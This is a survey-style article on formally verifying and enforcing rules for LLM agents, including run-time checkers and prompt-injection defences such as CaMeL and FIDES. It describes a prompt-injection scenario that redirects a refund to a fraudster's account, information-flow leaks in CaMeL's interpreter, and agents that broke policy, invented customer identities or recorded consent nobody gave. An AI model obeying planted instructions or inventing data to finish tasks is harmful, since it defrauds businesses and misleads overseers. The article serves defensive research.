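The loop body runs the rest of the loop, s, and then runs it again on the result. If x has type τ, so do s x and s (s x). The number of unfoldings, U(n), satisfies U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2U(n−1), so U(n) = 2^n − 1, which gives 1, 3 and 7 for n = 1, 2 and 3. For n = 20 that is 1,048,575 unfoldings, compared with 20 if the body ran the rest of the loop only once. The loop still ends, because n falls by one at each level of nesting, but if each unfolding makes one model call at one cent, the calls cost $10,485.75.

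The cost bound has another fault, which affects ordinary loops as well. Its proof allows one oracle call per round, but a normal round contains a model call and then a tool call. When Liu tests the bound on real runs, he counts two calls per round. This predicts 40 calls for a research agent limited to 20 rounds, and the agent made 15.

Both faults look repairable. The cost bound needs a factor for the number of calls in a round. To fix the bound on unfoldings, the calculus could give the rest-of-loop function an affine type, which would let a program use it at most once. The printed theorem is false as a statement about every well-typed body, but its limit of n rounds holds for the loops that Liu builds from ordinary tool-using agents, because those loops already continue at most once per round.

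Liu also reports checking the theory in Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules. The Coq code has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, with no gaps in the proofs. But Coq can't confirm that the formal statement matches the one printed in the paper. Since the double call breaks the printed bound, the Coq version must state something weaker or rely on a restriction that the printed types lack. The Coq version also treats every model call and tool call as a function that always returns an answer. Real services time out and rate-limit requests, so the termination result doesn't cover an agent that waits forever on one call.

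### Incomplete files and broken agents

Liu turned the theory into a lint tool, a program that checks a file for known kinds of faults without running it. Liu ran the tool on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. These text files typically specify an agent's model, prompt, tools and loop limit. The tool reported at least one error in 786 files (94.1%). The problem it reported most often, in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. The system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, was empty in 282 files.

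The 94.1% figure is the share that Liu calls "structurally incomplete", meaning that the file alone does not define a complete agent. Such an agent may still work, because many developers supply the missing part in Python code. In CrewAI, which accounts for 441 of the files, developers are meant to define tools in that code. To find out how often an error was real, Liu took a random sample of 50 cases from the other libraries and inspected the projects by hand. In 27 cases the item was missing, and in 23 the code or the environment settings provided it. That is a precision of 54%, so an error from the configuration file alone was weak evidence of a fault.

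Multiplying 94.1% by 54% would not give the share of faulty agents either, because the first figure counts files, the second counts errors, and the sample left out the largest library. Liu does break down the complaint about endless loops. Of the 483 files with this complaint, 300 rely on the library to stop them and 95 limit the number of rounds. The other 88, about a tenth of all the files, showed no way to stop.

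When the tool also read the Python code, its precision rose to 96% on the same 50 errors and to 100% on a larger sample of 175. The 100% figure is weaker than it looks because, for CrewAI, Liu based the correct answers on knowledge of how the library works instead of inspecting each project. In a separate test, Liu inserted 42 faults into ten working configurations. The tool found all of them and raised no false alarms on the originals.

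The rules therefore seem to work when the tool has access to the whole design. In almost half of the hand-checked cases, no single file contained the whole design. This limits every method of this kind in practice, because a proof about a configuration file holds for the running agent only if nothing outside the file changes the design.

### Contracts for each step

A step may lack information it needs even if the steps are in the right order and the types fit. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks for such gaps with Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians use to check theorems. Each step has a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the step runs, and a postcondition, which should hold afterwards. The proof must show that the earlier steps establish every precondition.

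In the refund agent, the reader's postcondition might be that the record contains an order number and a request type. If the planner's precondition also requires the condition of the item, and no earlier step guarantees that information, the proof fails at the planner and the developer knows what is missing.

Contracts can also cover the workflow as a whole. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow for fixing software bugs in which every step ran without access to the earlier conversation, although the instructions repeatedly referred to it. Each instruction looked sensible by itself, but the step meant to verify the fix lacked access to the evidence it needed from a previous step. Another workflow answered multiple-choice questions by judging the options one at a time with earlier verdicts visible, so those verdicts could influence later ones. The proof of its contract failed because the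 contract required independent judgements.

A model call has no code that Lean could analyse, so the method assumes that whenever a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. This assumption is called LLMExec. If the planner's postcondition were "has obtained approval before paying", the proof would assume what the shop wants to establish. A pass therefore shows that each step would have what it needs if the earlier steps did their work, but not that the agent keeps to a rule when one of them fails. Model checking, by contrast, allows the model to return anything, so it covers the worst output.

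Wang and colleagues state the assumption, and another part of their system checks the traces of finished runs to see whether each step met its contract. A language model writes the contracts, because writing them by hand would take too long. The team reviewed all 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows and found 36 errors (2.47%), and correcting them changed no verdict. For 158 of those conditions, the check on a finished run also relies on a language model's judgement.

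In the paper's main result, workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by 11.94 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidate workflows. For each of two tasks, the team randomly chose three that had passed and three that had failed, and ran them with five other models.

| Task | Passed | Failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
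| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The headline figure is the mean of the two differences, measured against workflows with detected faults. It therefore does not measure how much verification improves an agent over a competent unverified design or a single good prompt. Each group has only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could shift an average by several points.

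A smaller repair experiment gives better evidence that the detected faults matter, because the team changed only what Lean had flagged. Giving the steps in one failing bug-fixing workflow access to the conversation raised the success rate from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. In a failing workflow for the paper questions, the step that chose the final answer did not receive the reasons behind the earlier verdicts. Passing them on raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. Even a capable reader of the instructions can miss these faults. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to score the six bug-fixing workflows, it gave the failing ones higher marks on average than the passing ones.

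The other reported gain, 7.47 points, comes from revising a workflow after it has failed on a problem. A language model receives a diagnosis of the step that went wrong and the results of the software's tests, then rewrites the workflow, and the agent tries the same problem again. According to the paper's text, this raised the share of software problems solved from 56.93% to 64.40%. The results for the individual models imply 58.27% and 65.73%, which is the same gain. The baseline is the first attempt, so the gain includes whatever a second attempt with test feedback would have achieved without any formal method. The paper questions had no such feedback. On 20 of them that the agents had initially failed, the share solved was about 7 percentage points higher when the rewrite used the formal diagnosis than when a model rewrote the workflow alone.

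### Agents that make up their plans as they go

All of these methods start from a finite design fixed in advance, and many useful agents do not fit that requirement well. A research agent decides as it works which sources to open, writes small programs, and may start helper agents with instructions it has just written. Nobody can draw the graph of such an agent beforehand. If developers must choose, they may well give up a proof to keep this flexibility.

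But the graph can leave out the details of open-ended work by putting it all into one step, where the agent may use a fixed set of tools in any order and any number of times. Suppose the shop wants its agent to investigate suspicious claims by searching old orders, comparing photographs and running code. The developer adds a step called `investigate`, with arrows to and from `plan`. No approval or refund can occur inside this step, so the monitor's state doesn't change there. The search of the repaired design now reaches two more pairs, (investigate, not approved) and (investigate, approved), and neither is a violation. The refund rule therefore still holds for every run, and proving it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do while it investigates.

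The proof holds only if the investigation has no way to pay. If its code runs on a machine that stores the shop's banking password, that code could send money directly, and the graph would be wrong. The developer has to keep the password off the machine, restrict the machine's network access, and apply the same limits to any helper agents. This is feasible for a rule about a few dangerous tools. A rule about the investigation itself, such as a limit on how many customer records the agent may read, cannot be proved from the coarse graph, which leaves out events within the investigation. The developer would need a finer graph or a check on each action as it happens. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, captured what people meant, and left the agent useful.

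A purely prompt-based agent amounts to a single open-ended step that includes the payment tool, so a coarse graph helps only after the developer removes the tool from that step.

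## Does blocking forbidden actions at run time make an agent safe?

A run-time checker needs only the agent's proposed action and a record of what has happened so far, not a graph of the agent's steps. It can therefore supervise an agent that plans as it goes, which a proof over a workflow graph can cover only coarsely. But blocking a payment leaves the complaint unsettled, and experiments have given different results for how often agents then find a permitted way to settle it.

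### One refund request, step by step

Suppose the planner in the refund agent outputs `refund(order 4417, £40)` before any member of staff has answered. Without a checker, the orchestration code would send this call straight to the payment tool. With one, the call takes a longer route:

1. The code holds the call back and passes it to the checker.
2. The checker reads the state of the run. The log contains a lookup of order 4417 and a request for approval, but no reply.
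3. It finds the rules that apply to refunds. The shop has one, which requires an earlier approval for the same order and the same amount.
4. It adds the proposed call to the end of the log and tests the rule. The log contains no matching approval, so the verdict is a violation.
5. It carries out the response that the developer chose for this rule.

The checker could block the call and return a short explanation, which the code adds to the planner's next prompt. It could also ask a member of staff directly, replace the refund with a request for approval, or end the run. If a member of staff later approves the refund and the planner proposes it again, the call satisfies the rule and the refund goes through. If the planner proposes £400 instead, the checker blocks the call because the amount differs from the one approved.

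Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Their example is a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is usually the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name. This rule makes the agent ask first unless the money is going to a family member:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
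end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the exclamation mark means "not". The condition `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function that a programmer has to write. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the run, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and let it plan again.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. A household robot agent carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories without rules, and carried out none with them. One rule, which allows the robot to pour liquid only onto things that may get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. A driving agent obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios.

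The results for an agent that writes and runs Python code are harder to interpret. It received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% appears to leave out two categories in which the programs did not contain the intended fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a run of the coding agent.

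### The same rule in a prompt

Writing the rule into the planner's prompt instead would make an early refund less likely but wouldn't prevent it. The customer's complaint is in the same prompt, and a moving story could lead the planner to break the rule. A checker written as ordinary code doesn't take the complaint as input, so the story can change the checker's result only by first changing the data it relies on.

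In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents follow rules given only in a prompt. They tested the agents on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline) in which a second language model plays the customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93.04% of the tasks, but Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did so in only 37.69%.

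The team also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance fell to 23.53% on these tasks. In one task from the benchmark, a customer wanted her refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the card she had paid with. The prompt prohibited this, but the model tried to do it anyway. These are 2025 models, and later ones may follow rules more often, but a lower rate of violations would not guarantee compliance.

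Moving the rule out of the agent's prompt achieves less if the checker is also a language model. Kamath and colleagues also tried DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks each action against a policy written in English. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B kept to the shop's policy in 77.10% of tasks but completed only 9.57% of tasks correctly and within the rules, compared with 25.52% without a guard.

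### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The refund rule is harder to check than a spending limit because it depends on earlier events. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that developers ship with agents, such as AgentSpec, mostly test one call or one prompt at a time. An AgentSpec condition can in principle be a function of the whole run so far. But the language has no words for "before" or "after", so the programmer has to write the code in that function that checks the order of events.

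Kamath and colleagues built these words into the rule language of their own system, Agent-C. The shop's rule would look like this:

```
before(refund(order=x, amount=a), True,
       f:approve(order=y, amount=b),
       output(f) == "yes" && x == y && a == b)
```

`True` means that the rule applies to every refund. Agent-C translates the rule into a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists":

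for every time t: if the call at t is a refund, then there exists an earlier time t′ at which the call is an approval, its answer is "yes", and its order and amount equal those at t

This still lets the agent pay twice on one approval. A second rule can prevent that by forbidding any sequence of two refunds for the same order:

```
not Seq(refund(order=x), True, refund(order=y), x == y)
```

Rules can also refer to the shop's database through functions that the tools' developers supply. In the PayPal case, a rule used one such function to compare the proposed payment method with the one on record. With this rule in place, the agent refused the request and passed the customer to a human.

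Agent-C tests a proposed call with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver takes the rules and the log with the proposed call added, then searches for a way to finish the run that satisfies every rule. If the agent proposes a refund without an approval, no later event can make the run satisfy the rules, so the solver finds no valid way to finish and Agent-C discards the call. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver runs out of time.

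Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is still producing its output. With an open model, it generates the tool's name, then each argument, and runs the solver once the call is complete. If the call fails the check, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and samples again. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole answer and requests a new one. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's next prompt.

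Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the log with that call added also complies. The proof is short because the algorithm returns a call from the model only after a positive answer from the solver. The proof assumes that the database functions are correct and that no other process changes the data between the check and the call. The second assumption could fail in a real shop, where an employee might cancel an order after the check but before the payment.

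The log must also be accurate. For rules that require a customer's consent, the team added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer agreed. If the model can call this tool at any time, it can record consent that nobody gave, and the solver will accept it. The refund agent should therefore take approval from the staff member's screen, not from the planner.

A checker can contain mistakes. A programmer might, for example, record an approval when the planner requests one instead of when a person grants it. VeriGuard, a 2025 system that Dantas and colleagues class under theorem proving, addresses this by using a prover to check the policy's code against a formal contract before the agent runs. The proved policy then serves as the monitor during the run. For the refund agent, the contract could state that the monitor returns "allow" only if the log contains a matching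 approval from staff. A monitor that recorded requests as approvals would fail the proof before the agent handled any money.

### Rules that only the end of a run can settle

Suppose the shop also requires a receipt after every refund. When the agent tries to issue a refund, it hasn't sent the receipt but still could, so the solver finds a valid ending and Agent-C allows the refund. If the agent then stops, Agent-C can mark the ending as an error, but it can't make the model send the receipt. So the main theorem about whole runs covers only those that end without such an error.

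Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, handle the two kinds of rule separately. Before each call, their program tests the rules that an unfinished run can already break. After the run, it tests all of them and calculates a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 5 to getting approval before payment, 3 to looking up the order first, and 2 to sending the receipt. An agent that only forgets the receipt scores 0.8, and one whose only mistake is paying before approval scores 0.5. No human or model has to judge the run, and the broken rules show where the agent went wrong. The score is less suitable for a firm rule, because an average of 0.9 could mean that every run had a small flaw or that one run in ten broke every rule. It also depends on the weights the developer chooses.

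Elkoussy and Perez used the score to compare ways of responding to a violation. They tested seven models on 12 types of artificial workflow, some requiring as many as 50 tool calls. In the setting they call block-and-warn, the program blocks a forbidden call and explains why, but lets the same call through if the model repeats it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for the weakest, and raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. Two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of one rule, gave four models their worst results because they had no chance to recover.

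Models rarely repeated a call after a warning, so a warning may be enough for procedures where an occasional lapse does little damage. For payments, the shop would want a block that holds however often the planner repeats the call, along with an explanation and a chance to try something else.

The score can also be used to train models. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward in which the score counted for half. On types of workflow not seen in training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. A checker should have fewer calls to block after such training, but it is still needed because a trained model can still break a rule.

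### Blocking violations and finishing tasks

The shop wants its agent to finish tasks and follow the rules, and the safe success rate counts only the tasks where it does both. Suppose an agent finishes 30 of 100 tasks within the rules, finishes 50 by breaking a rule, and fails the other 20. Its safe success rate is 30%. If a checker blocks all 50 violations and the agent gives up each time, the rate is still 30%, but 70 customers are left without a result instead of 20.

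The rate rises only if the agent finds a permitted route after a block. It falls if the checker stops harmless actions. With s for the share of tasks finished safely before, u for the share finished by breaking a rule, r for the fraction of u that the agent now finishes properly, and f for the fraction of s that the checker wrongly prevents:

new safe success rate = s(1 − f) + ru

If the agent recovers in half of the 50 cases and the checker spoils 3 of the 30 safe ones, the new rate is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 52%.

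Agent-C's results suggest that recovery is common. What Kamath and colleagues call utility is the safe success rate. For the 115 ordinary shop tasks they report:

| Model | Compliance, prompt only | Compliance, Agent-C | Safe success, prompt only | Safe success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.48% | 100% | 11.30% | 42.11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.69% | 100% | 25.52% | 53.31% |
| GPT-5 | 91.88% | 100% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
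| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.04% | 100% | 76.52% | 80.46% |

The models that broke the most rules improved the most. The figures do not show that the agents finished more tasks overall, because a task finished by breaking a rule counts as a failure in the "prompt only" column, and with Agent-C the model may have finished the same task without breaking a rule.

On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised safe success from 42.00% to 43.54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38.00% to 42.84% for GPT-5. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had slightly higher safe success on these tasks than Agent-C (38.67% against 35.83%), but it allowed violations in about a fifth of them. Resampling during generation also helped Qwen3-8B, whose safe success on the shop tasks fell from 42.11% to 36.52% when it had to restart its whole answer after each rejected call. Checking made the average task with Qwen3-32B take 44% longer than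 it did without a guard.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on the same benchmark. In its simplest design, one model acts directly. In another, the model plans, proposes an action and then acts as a verifier, accepting or rejecting the action under a third prompt that contains the safety policy. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a row, the code lets the last proposal through. The team recorded 2,970 runs with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, including some in which the verifier's prompt did not contain the policy.

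| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, safety verifier | Safe success, safety verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden proposals, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in every setting in the table. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation, since designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

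### Why so few tasks ended safely

The low rates of safe success came mainly from invented data. Blocking did not cause them, because they were close to zero before anyone added a verifier. When the customer in one shop task didn't want to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no right to open. Sah and colleagues found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs.

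The verifier was poorly equipped to stop this because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The agent needs such tools to establish who the customer is. The required identity check therefore happened in the right order but used a false identity.

The 94.1% figure probably leaves out most of these cases. If the verifier had missed only 5.9% of all forbidden proposals, it would have blocked about 16 for each one it missed. A violation in nearly every run would then require about 16 rejections per run. Across all the designs with a verifier, the study counted 2,414 series of rejections in 1,980 runs, or about 1.2 per run, and more than 95% of those series were a single rejection.

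Sah and colleagues also blame the models' poor ability to recover from a block, but their figures suggest this matters less than the paper claims. Among runs with no tool error, 21.3% succeeded when the verifier rejected nothing and 18.7% succeeded when it rejected at least one proposal, so the models failed at most tasks either way. Letting a proposal through after three rejections also had little effect, because it happened in only 28 runs.

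The true safe success rates may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. The paper's example of a safe recovery is a run in which GPT-OSS-20B handles an airline task under the safety verifier, yet the paper reports no safe successes for that setting. Its definition of a data violation may explain the mismatch. The definition includes identifiers that did not come from the system's own records, which, taken literally, would count a booking number that the customer typed in.

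### Why the two studies disagree

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's safe success on the shop tasks to 42.11%, and Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues used. A more likely reason is the information each checker had. Agent-C's rule for opening an order requires an earlier identity lookup whose result matches the order's owner in the database. "John Doe" would fail this test unless he owned the order. A verifier that only reads text can't reliably tell whether an identifier came from the customer or the model made it up.

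Sah and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, code that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results, but they didn't test it. Elkoussy and Perez have a related rule that every name and number in an answer to a question about software must appear in some tool's output. For a shop, such a rule would also have to accept details the customer supplied, or the agent could never look up an order.

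The studies also measured violations differently. Kamath and colleagues tested compliance with the written policy whose rules they had encoded for Agent-C, so a perfect score is close to what the proof predicts. An agent that invented a detail no rule covers would still count as compliant. Sah and colleagues searched the finished runs for invented data whether or not the verifier had been looking for it. (How well the encoded rules match the policy is a further question.)

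The two studies also used different models to simulate customers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tests of Agent-C, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in the other study. A weak model in that role might leave out details that the agent needs. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed until someone runs both checkers with the same agent, customers and audit. The results are at least consistent with the formula above. Blocking raises safe success when the checker can consult reliable data and the agent can take the permitted route.

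### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence with GRADE, a scale for how much confidence a body of studies justifies in a claim. They gave seven of the nine main claims the lowest grade, Very Low, and the other two Moderate. A Very Low grade means further studies will probably change the figures substantially. Each of those seven claims is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

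The evidence for the verifier tax is weak because it comes from a single study. The review attributes the low safe success rates to agents finding other unsafe routes after an action was blocked, but that explanation fits poorly with the near-zero rates without any verifier. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, and cite a study of household agents in which it reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

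The review has weaknesses, which its authors report. One person selected the 38 studies. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026, they largely agreed on which papers to include, but the new search returned only 13 of the original 38. It also found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. Several of these describe run-time guards, such as GuardAgent, so the review's grades omit some of the evidence on enforcement.

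## Can the design stop untrusted text from steering the agent?

Suppose a fraudster knows that order 4417 was for a kettle and writes to the shop as if he were the customer. He says the kettle arrived broken and adds a few lines telling the agent that paying refunds into a different bank account is normal shop policy. A member of staff approves the £40 refund, and the planner pays it to the fraudster. The agent has followed the shop's rule, because the approval came before the payment and matched the order and the amount. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for this kind of attack, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that the agent was supposed to treat only as data.

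### One stream of text

The planner is vulnerable because the email reaches it in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software marks each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But these marks are also tokens in that sequence, so nothing guarantees that the planner will use the email only as information and not follow instructions in it.

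Developers train models to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, and this helps some models much more than others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, with no protection in the agent's design. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because attackers in a large public competition, who could adapt to each model, succeeded against every leading model tested.

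A second model that screens incoming text makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to fool both models, but the screening model can be manipulated in the same way. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point to image recognition, where researchers have tried for over a decade to make networks resist deliberately misleading inputs and have not solved the problem. They recommend designing the system so that it stays secure even when an attacker fools the model.

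### The refund request in CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

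CaMeL trusts the user's request, so in the refund agent the user has to be a member of staff, and the customer's email has to arrive as data. Suppose she types, "Refund order 4417 if I approve it. The customer's email says where to send the money." The privileged model might write this:

```
email = read_email(order=4417)
account = quarantined_model("Find the account for the refund", email)
order = lookup(4417)
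if request_approval(4417, order.price) == "yes":
    refund(4417, order.price, account)
```

No model has read the email at this point. As the interpreter runs the program, it labels each value with its source and who may read it.

| Step | Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the email | full text, with the planted lines | customer's email | staff, customer |
| find the account | the fraudster's account number | customer's email, through the quarantined model | staff, customer |
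| look up the order | £40 and the account that paid for it | shop's database | staff, customer |
| request approval | "yes" | member of staff | staff |

The planted lines reach only the quarantined model. They may well cause it to return the fraudster's account number. The interpreter stores that number in the variable `account` and never passes it to the privileged model.

Before making the payment, the interpreter passes the proposed call and its labels to a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The shop's policy might accept an account number only if it came from the staff member's request or the shop's database. This account number came from an email, so the interpreter blocks the payment. If the program had used the account number in the order record, the same policy would have allowed the payment.

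Without the policy, the fraudster would have received £40 even though the agent followed its program exactly. Separating the two models stops him from adding a step, such as a second payment, but the labels are needed to stop him from filling in the details of an existing step. The list of permitted readers guards against leaks in the same way. If a program tried to send the order record to a supplier, a policy could refuse because the supplier is not on the list.

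In this run the refusal comes only after a member of staff has spent time on the approval. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the program before any of it runs. It turns the program into a finite graph and gives it to a model checker, along with rules such as this one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every run", and a tainted value is one that derives from an untrusted source. The program's text already shows that `account` comes from the quarantined model, so a rule like this would reject the plan before the agent opened the email. CaMeLoT then describes the violation to the privileged model, which can write another plan, perhaps using the account on record.

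This partly solves a problem with proofs about an agent's design, which need a graph that developers fix in advance. Here the agent makes its own plan, and the checker gets a new graph each time. The checker raises some false alarms because CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any round. The interpreter still has to check rules that depend on actual values, such as who can read a particular document, when the plan runs.

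### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch. Adding a policy also protects the values in each call, but only as far as the policy covers them.

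Neither property ensures that the email is true. If the program pays whenever the customer reports damage, the fraudster can get paid by lying about the kettle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change the schedule he receives. The protection also doesn't cover the user's own request. If the member of staff copies part of a malicious email into her request, the privileged model will treat it as an instruction from her.

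Control-flow integrity is also only as strict as the program the model writes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) gave CaMeL a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose any of them. With the policies switched off, attacks succeeded this way even though the agent never departed from its plan.

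Garby and colleagues also found faults in the way CaMeL's interpreter keeps its labels. Inserting an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text, for example, could make the result count as trusted. Another fault involves code that the interpreter skips. Suppose that a customer's balance is secret and a program contains these lines:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: low = False
if low: rich = False
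if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 1,000, the third line sets `low` to False and the interpreter marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` keeps its original value and its public label, and the email goes out. Otherwise, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is above 1,000, although no value with a secret label reaches the email. A planner that has read only an honest request has little reason to write such a program, so this leak matters more for the claim of a guarantee than for everyday use.

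CaMeL retries failed programs, which creates another leak. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Over many retries, an attacker could recover the secret one bit at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues censor the error messages that return to the planner, which reduces the problem, but they don't prove that this stops the leak.

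Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMbda, with an interpreter they verified in the proof assistant Lean. They prove that if a program never overrides a label, changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of its trusted results, though it may change whether the program finishes. This guarantee is stronger than control-flow integrity, which lets untrusted data choose between branches. It still depends on the developer to label the sources correctly and put checks in front of every sensitive tool.

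### Labels without a fixed program

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It labels each value to show whether it is trusted and who may read it. A value made from two others is untrusted if either of them is, and it can be read only by people who may read both. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of the two.

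If an ordinary agent loop relied on labels alone, everything the planner produced after reading an untrusted email would count as untrusted, and a strict policy would block every later payment. FIDES therefore puts the email's text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the text.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what the email contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a short list, and show that answer to the planner. A yes-or-no answer holds only one bit, too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow a consequential action after the planner sees it, although the attacker can still cause the answer to be wrong.

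FIDES has two basic policies. A consequential call must come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments, and each piece of information may go only to people on its list of readers. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message. For the refund agent, they would require a trusted account number, so the fraudster's payment would fail as it did in CaMeL.

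The proof for FIDES covers explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly to a place where outsiders can see it. It doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent writes to a supplier only when a claim exceeds £500, a supplier who gets a letter can infer that the claim is above that amount. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

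### Narrower agents

CaMeL and FIDES try to protect agents that handle many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They propose six design patterns that restrict what an agent can do, all based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

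Willison's pair of models is one of the six patterns, and CaMeL's program is an example of another. The rest are simpler. In the action-selector pattern, the shop's model would translate each request into one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to the refund form, and would never see the result. In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any data, so an attacker can't add a call. Without labels, though, he can still change the account number inside one.

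The map-reduce pattern suits large batches of text, such as emails. A separate model call reads each email and returns only whether it is a refund request, and ordinary code collects the answers. A malicious email can make the model misclassify it, but it can't affect how the agent sorts the others. Context minimisation deals with text in the request itself. The model turns the customer's question into a database query, and the code then deletes the question from the prompt so its wording can't influence the reply.

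These restrictions would matter little to a shop that wants one agent for one job. They would be much harder to accept in an office assistant, whose appeal is that people can ask it for almost anything.

### Attacks and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, so stopping them all does not show that a design would withstand a determined attacker.

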